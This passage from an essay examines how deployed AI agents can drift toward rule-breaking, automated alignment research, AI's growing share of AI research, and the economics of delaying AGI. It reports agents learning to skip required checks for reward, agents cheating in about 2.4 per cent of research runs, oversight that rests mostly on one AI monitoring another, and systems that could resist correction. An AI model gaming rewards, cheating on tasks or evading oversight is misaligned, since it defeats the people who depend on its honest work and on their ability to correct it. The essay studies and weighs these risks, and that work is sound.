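In the GPT-4o episode, people chose the reward and could change it. An agent that keeps learning from its work after release may instead pick up habits that nobody chose. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes experiments on two ways this could happen. In the first, a single agent repeatedly earns a high reward by breaking its rules and gradually breaks them more often. In the second, rule-breaking spreads through a group as agents copy one another.

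The experiments covered both open and closed language models. The benefits of their original training eroded rapidly, and models that initially followed their rules became much like models without that training. Current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

To see why drift can be fast, suppose a customer-service agent has to confirm each caller's identity but gets the same reward per call whether it does or not. If skipping the check halves the time per call, it doubles the agent's reward per hour. An agent that learns from its rewards will then tend to skip the check, even if its original training made this rare. But if an auditor caught one in ten skipped checks and deducted the reward for 20 calls each time, the agent would lose more than it gained by skipping. The experiments therefore show that drift can occur when breaking rules increases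 the reward, but not how often this is the case in real jobs.

Using AI agents in teams may add to the problem. A study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents, but less aligned ones. If customers pay for effectiveness and can't easily see that the teams are less aligned, they will choose the teams.

### Repairing the faults

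Developers can also use AI to correct bad behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an automated agent that retrained language models, with little human help, to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and violations of privacy.

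For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. A separate AI monitor checked the code before the method ran. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could not train the small model on their own answers or a stronger model's. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the small model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

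Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model starts at 0.4 out of 1 and reaches 0.7, it has closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, for example, a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other would score 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under an ordinary average.

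The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did best on reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the user wants) and worst on sycophancy, the fault that had embarrassed OpenAI. Sycophancy may be hard to remove because a model has to stop agreeing with false claims but still agree with true ones.

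On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise more than 150 methods in a single run. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise an idea and could not improve it after seeing the result. But developers could give agents the same advantage in practice, and an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 Anthropic paid its researchers.

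In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap in 60 hours, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72 per cent. This is encouraging for using weaker AI to align stronger AI, but the test covered only the ten chosen faults, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others.

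Anthropic also cautions that some faults are so rare or new that no test for them exists, and that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. It adds that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because developers keep training their models to be better at profitable work, and the drift experiments suggest that good behaviour can weaken.

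A monitor found that agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs (2.4 per cent), and the researchers excluded those runs. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's misconduct still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models.

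### Who selects when AI builds AI

In the repair study, people chose the faults, the tests and the limits, and the agents did nearly everything else. AI is taking over other research in a similar way. Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of their mathematical results and had each model check the other's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

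In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and it had not reached level 5 in any of the work measured.

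Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate AI's contribution, or miss work that people did away from their keyboards. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work, and the lack of a standard method. A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to come from such errors, but the exact level is uncertain.

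The index also measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, Anthropic would also have to do the remaining 74 per cent about one and a half times as fast. People can therefore lose control over a growing share of the decisions about the next model before they see new models appearing much more often.

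Human supervision of this work is already thin. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it was carried out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

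Business Today says the second system flagged one or two records in every thousand. Together, the figures imply that it reviewed 50 to 100 million records a week, and that people saw at most about one in a million. People still select by setting the agents' goals, writing the monitors' rules and deciding which model to release. But their accuracy, the s in Lo and Zhao's model, now depends mostly on how well one AI system judges another. Anthropic could check that by having people read a random sample of the records the monitors passed as harmless, as well as the 50 worst.

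## How uncertainty bears on acting early or holding back

Anthropic doesn't need to know how dangerous its agents are before it starts having people read a random sample of the monitors' records, because this would take little time or money. A year's pause or a worldwide limit on chips would require far greater sacrifices, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or which rules would make it safer.

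Both sides appeal to this ignorance. People who want to act early say that nobody can rule out a disaster, and that it would be too late to act after one. People who want to hold back say that nobody understands AGI well enough to choose the right remedy. Someone can accept both arguments, since one is about the danger and the other is about the remedy, but then has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of acting late.

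### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of its first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Before the larger problems became clear, people had built whole cities around driving.

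Governments can still influence the few companies and chip makers developing AGI, but nobody has seen the technology they would be regulating. Later, hospitals, banks and armies may depend on it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) adds that governments tend to fall behind anyway, because developers know more about their products and can pay higher salaries. Waiting normally leads to better decisions, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the case for intervening can weaken over time. If thousands of firms use the same faulty trading program, a regulator who waits for full information may find that the losses have already spread.

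Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* compares the present to the Cambrian explosion, when the animals that happened to survive gave rise to most of today's major animal groups. If the comparison holds, people have the most influence over AI now. But the article concedes that computer scientists don't know how AI will progress over the next ten years, so acting early means acting without that knowledge.

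Some things about AI remain easy to change. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The dilemma is most serious for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights or losing control of a system that can resist correction.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed with rules that people could adjust as evidence came in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests predicting several possible futures early on, including which rules people living in them would accept, though for AGI even the arrival date is disputed.

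### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, for no more than five times the price. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 per cent figures gives a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039.

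In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said its much earlier dates had hardly changed and it was somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought those dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is a higher standard than the panel's, so the two groups disagree even more than their dates suggest. However, the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

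The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4 per cent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

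Neither forecast is very secure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible readings. The expert panel answered before METR's report came out, and it has been too cautious in the past. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Individual forecasters also change their minds a lot. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that no group's forecasts are reliable enough to rule in or rule out AGI arriving soon.

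A government can't simply plan for the average predicted date of AGI. A law that took as long as the European Union's AI Act would come too late for AGI in 2028 even if legislators began it today, but if AGI arrived in 2050, they would have time to replace the law several times. This is a reason to give the early dates more attention than their probability alone would suggest, since only people acting now can prepare for them. The uncertainty also favours measures that a government could easily reverse if AGI turned out to be decades away, such as a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one, over measures that are hard to reverse, such as dismantling a chip industry.

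### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices such as whether to develop a wild valley. A government that leaves the valley alone can still build next year, but once it has built, it can't get the wilderness back. If it expects to learn more in the meantime, waiting has extra value, now called option value, even for a government that doesn't mind risk.

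Releasing a dangerous AGI could be irreversible, which is a reason to wait. But waiting is useful only if people learn during the delay and would act on what they learn. Delay also isn't fully reversible, since people who die during it don't come back. A ban that no later generation could lift would also close off options. So the value of keeping options open is a much stronger reason for a pause that can be ended than for a permanent ban.

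Müller and colleagues went further and appealed to the precautionary principle. Boudry objected that the principle doesn't account for the harm of going without a technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has extended this objection, arguing that a strict version of the principle forbids every choice. For instance, holding back a vaccine until it is certain to be safe lets the disease kill people.

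This objection does not rule out modest precautions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of a loss of control only weakly plausible. It argues that what matters is whether the uncertainty is large enough to deserve sustained attention, and recommends monitoring and research. Both are worth funding even if the danger is unlikely. A year-long pause needs a stronger argument, including some estimate of what it would achieve.

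### What early steering could get wrong

The Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone in Britain to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, but the requirement also applied to the first petrol cars until a new law exempted them in 1896. Rules for AI could fit the technology just as badly. A limit on the computing used in training wouldn't stop a model from becoming more capable by reasoning for longer when it answers. Hayek's doubts about what planners can know are strongest here, because the planners would be regulating something that doesn't exist yet.

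Early steering could also prevent later generations from changing today's values. Aristotle defended slavery, and most societies of his time practised it. Their laws eventually changed, partly because every ruler died and every generation had to persuade the next. An AGI that enforced fixed rules would not die, and people could copy its aims exactly. If today's values contain errors as serious as Aristotle's, such a system might preserve those errors indefinitely.

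Uncertainty about which goals are right is a good reason not to give a powerful AI permanent goals. It is a much weaker reason not to slow down, because slowing down leaves the choice of goals to people who may know more. Leaving AGI to competition offers no protection against badly chosen goals, since the winner could impose its own values.

People who set up strong controls also don't know who will later run them. A licensing agency that is honest in 2027 might serve a would-be dictator in 2037. A legislature can reduce this danger by having the agency's powers expire unless legislators vote to renew them, but that won't help if the would-be dictator controls the legislature too.

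Finally, if careful developers hold back, less careful ones may take the lead. How serious this is depends on how much a delay would otherwise reduce the risk, which can be quantified.

### A break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75 per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Suppose safe AGI would end all deaths as soon as someone launched it, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching now, p′ the risk after a year's delay, and d the share of people who die during that year. The delay saves lives if

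(1 − d)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

which simplifies to

p − p′ > d(1 − p)/(1 − d)

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.0075, the right-hand side is 0.0068. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent or less. The required cut is slightly smaller than 0.75 percentage points because some of the people who die during the year would have died in a catastrophe anyway.

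| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Risk of 10%, AGI ends all deaths | 0.68 percentage points |
| The same, but risk of 50% | 0.38 points |
| The same, but risk of 1% | 0.75 points, or three quarters of the whole risk |
| Risk of 10%, AGI prevents only one death in five | 0.14 points |
| Risk of 10%, AGI ends all deaths, and ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.06 points |

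Future people matter so much because a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living, while a year's delay would barely change their number. If there are a thousand future people for each person alive today, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls to less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Almost any delay that made AGI safer would then be worth it.

A delay can also raise the risk. Suppose a year of safety research lowers the risk by 2 points, but the delay may hand the lead to a less careful developer, which would add 5 points. The delay is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 26 per cent. This concern applies far more to a single company than to a group that includes every serious rival.

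The same test applies at the end of each year. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk annually, a 10 per cent risk falls by 2 points in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 0.8 in the fifth. A sixth year would remove less than 0.7 points, so launching after five years would be better, at a risk of about 3.3 per cent. If research removed only a twentieth of the risk each year, even the first year would not be worth the wait.

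### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom (2026) works through a more detailed version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He prefers to compare building AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, while writers who want AI stopped often compare it to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

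(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure shows how strange it can be to maximise expected years. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 people in every 100 for certain if the other three could then live 1,400 years each, because their 4,200 years are more than the 4,000 that all 100 would otherwise live, yet most people would refuse. Bostrom's later models allow for some reluctance to gamble by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, which lengthens the best delay somewhat.

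When he assumes that waiting makes AI safer, his answers become less extreme. Unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow, the best delay is usually a few years at most. Both very fast and very slow research favour an early launch, because fast research soon removes most of the danger and slow research isn't worth waiting for.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore often recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

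Tests make the pause more useful. In one version of Bostrom's model, the system's risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Ignoring any safety work done in the meantime, one pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20 per cent, while one failure raises it to about 80. Launching after enough passes and waiting after failures works better than any fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge act on the results.

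That condition looks like the most doubtful part of his plan. A company that had just built AGI would be more tempted to press ahead than at any other point in the race, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. Bostrom thinks people may still have more control over whether to pause then than over when AGI arrives, which depends largely on competition. During the pause, the company would also have to contain a system cleverer than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If it couldn't, slowing down earlier would be safer, even if research went more slowly.

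In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The charge is partly fair, since many of Bostrom's scenarios favour launching superintelligence earlier than would happen by default. But the paper deliberately considers only people now alive, and Bostrom says in a note to the online version that other important factors would affect the overall answer. In 2003, he had argued that very long delays could be best if future people count and the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

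Even people alive today would want AGI at different dates. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying within a year. If the AI risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay is in that person's interest if it cuts the risk by 0.06 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying, the cut would have to be nearly 5 points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival would accept more. An elderly head of state or chief executive may therefore be a poor judge of the right date for everyone else.

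### How fatalism can make itself true

These calculations all assume that someone can choose when to launch. If every developer believes that rivals will race anyway, that choice may not exist. Fisher and Severini warned that belief in inevitability can have this effect.

In the earlier example, two equal companies each count a rival's success as half as good as their own. Going slowly together is worth about 0.71 to each, and racing against a slow rival is worth 0.6. A company that goes slowly while its rival races gets 0.3, and if both race, each gets 0.45. A company therefore does better by going slowly if it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. Both go slowly if they put that chance at 70 per cent, and both race if they put it at 40 per cent. In each case the rival does what the company thought more likely, even though the technology and the rewards are the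 same in both.

It is easier to be pessimistic about restraint when there are more rivals. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but a company faces four independent rivals and restraint works only if all four hold back. To justify holding back itself, the company would need to think each rival about 87 per cent likely to do the same.

Similarly, a sound bank can fail because every depositor expects the others to withdraw their money. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, and bank runs became much rarer, largely because depositors no longer had to worry about what the others would do. AI developers could get some of the same reassurance from promises that bind each of them only once the others have signed. The Montreal Protocol on CFCs, for example, could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified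 it.

Fatalism can also spread inside a company. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argues that developers are often caught in social dilemmas without realising it. It says they should take the most responsibility for early changes, because they are best placed to make them, and should not let fear of repercussions hold them back. An engineer may keep quiet about a fault because she assumes her colleagues don't care about it, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason.

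Optimism can't always prevent a race, because a company that minds losing enough will race even against a rival it trusts. Believing that AGI can be controlled also doesn't make it controllable, although believing that it can't be might discourage people from finding out whether it can.

### When small odds justify the effort

Whether an attempt is worth making depends on how much it changes the chance of success, how valuable success would be, and the attempt's downsides, including any harm it does if it fails. An attempt can therefore be worth making even when its chance of success is low.

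Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, and a campaign would raise the chance of getting the treaty from 2 to 3 per cent. The campaign would almost certainly fail, but it would still lower the overall risk by 0.05 of a percentage point, which is equivalent to saving about 4 million of the people now alive. If the treaty also delayed safe AGI by a year, that would cancel out roughly half a million of the lives saved. The remaining benefit, about 3.5 million lives, would still far outweigh the cost of all but a few campaigns.

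The answer changes if failure does damage. Suppose another plan has a 5 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 5 points. If it fails, careful developers will have stopped while others carried on, which raises the risk by 0.3 points. The expected gain is 0.25 points and the expected loss is about 0.29, so it would be better not to try. Bostrom gives a similar warning about badly run pauses. A failed threat to bomb data centres could do far more harm.

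An effort can also be worthless when success is likely. If a law is certain to pass, one more petition adds nothing, and the people behind it could do more good by working on something else.

The hardest cases combine a tiny chance with enormous stakes. Someone who counts trillions of future people can make almost any project look worthwhile by claiming that it lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth. Nobody could check such a figure, and supporters of a rival project could claim the same. An estimate of small odds is more believable when someone can explain how the effort would change the result. For example, an employee who asks for one more shutdown test before a release may have a 5 per cent chance of getting it, but knows which manager will decide and what the test might find.
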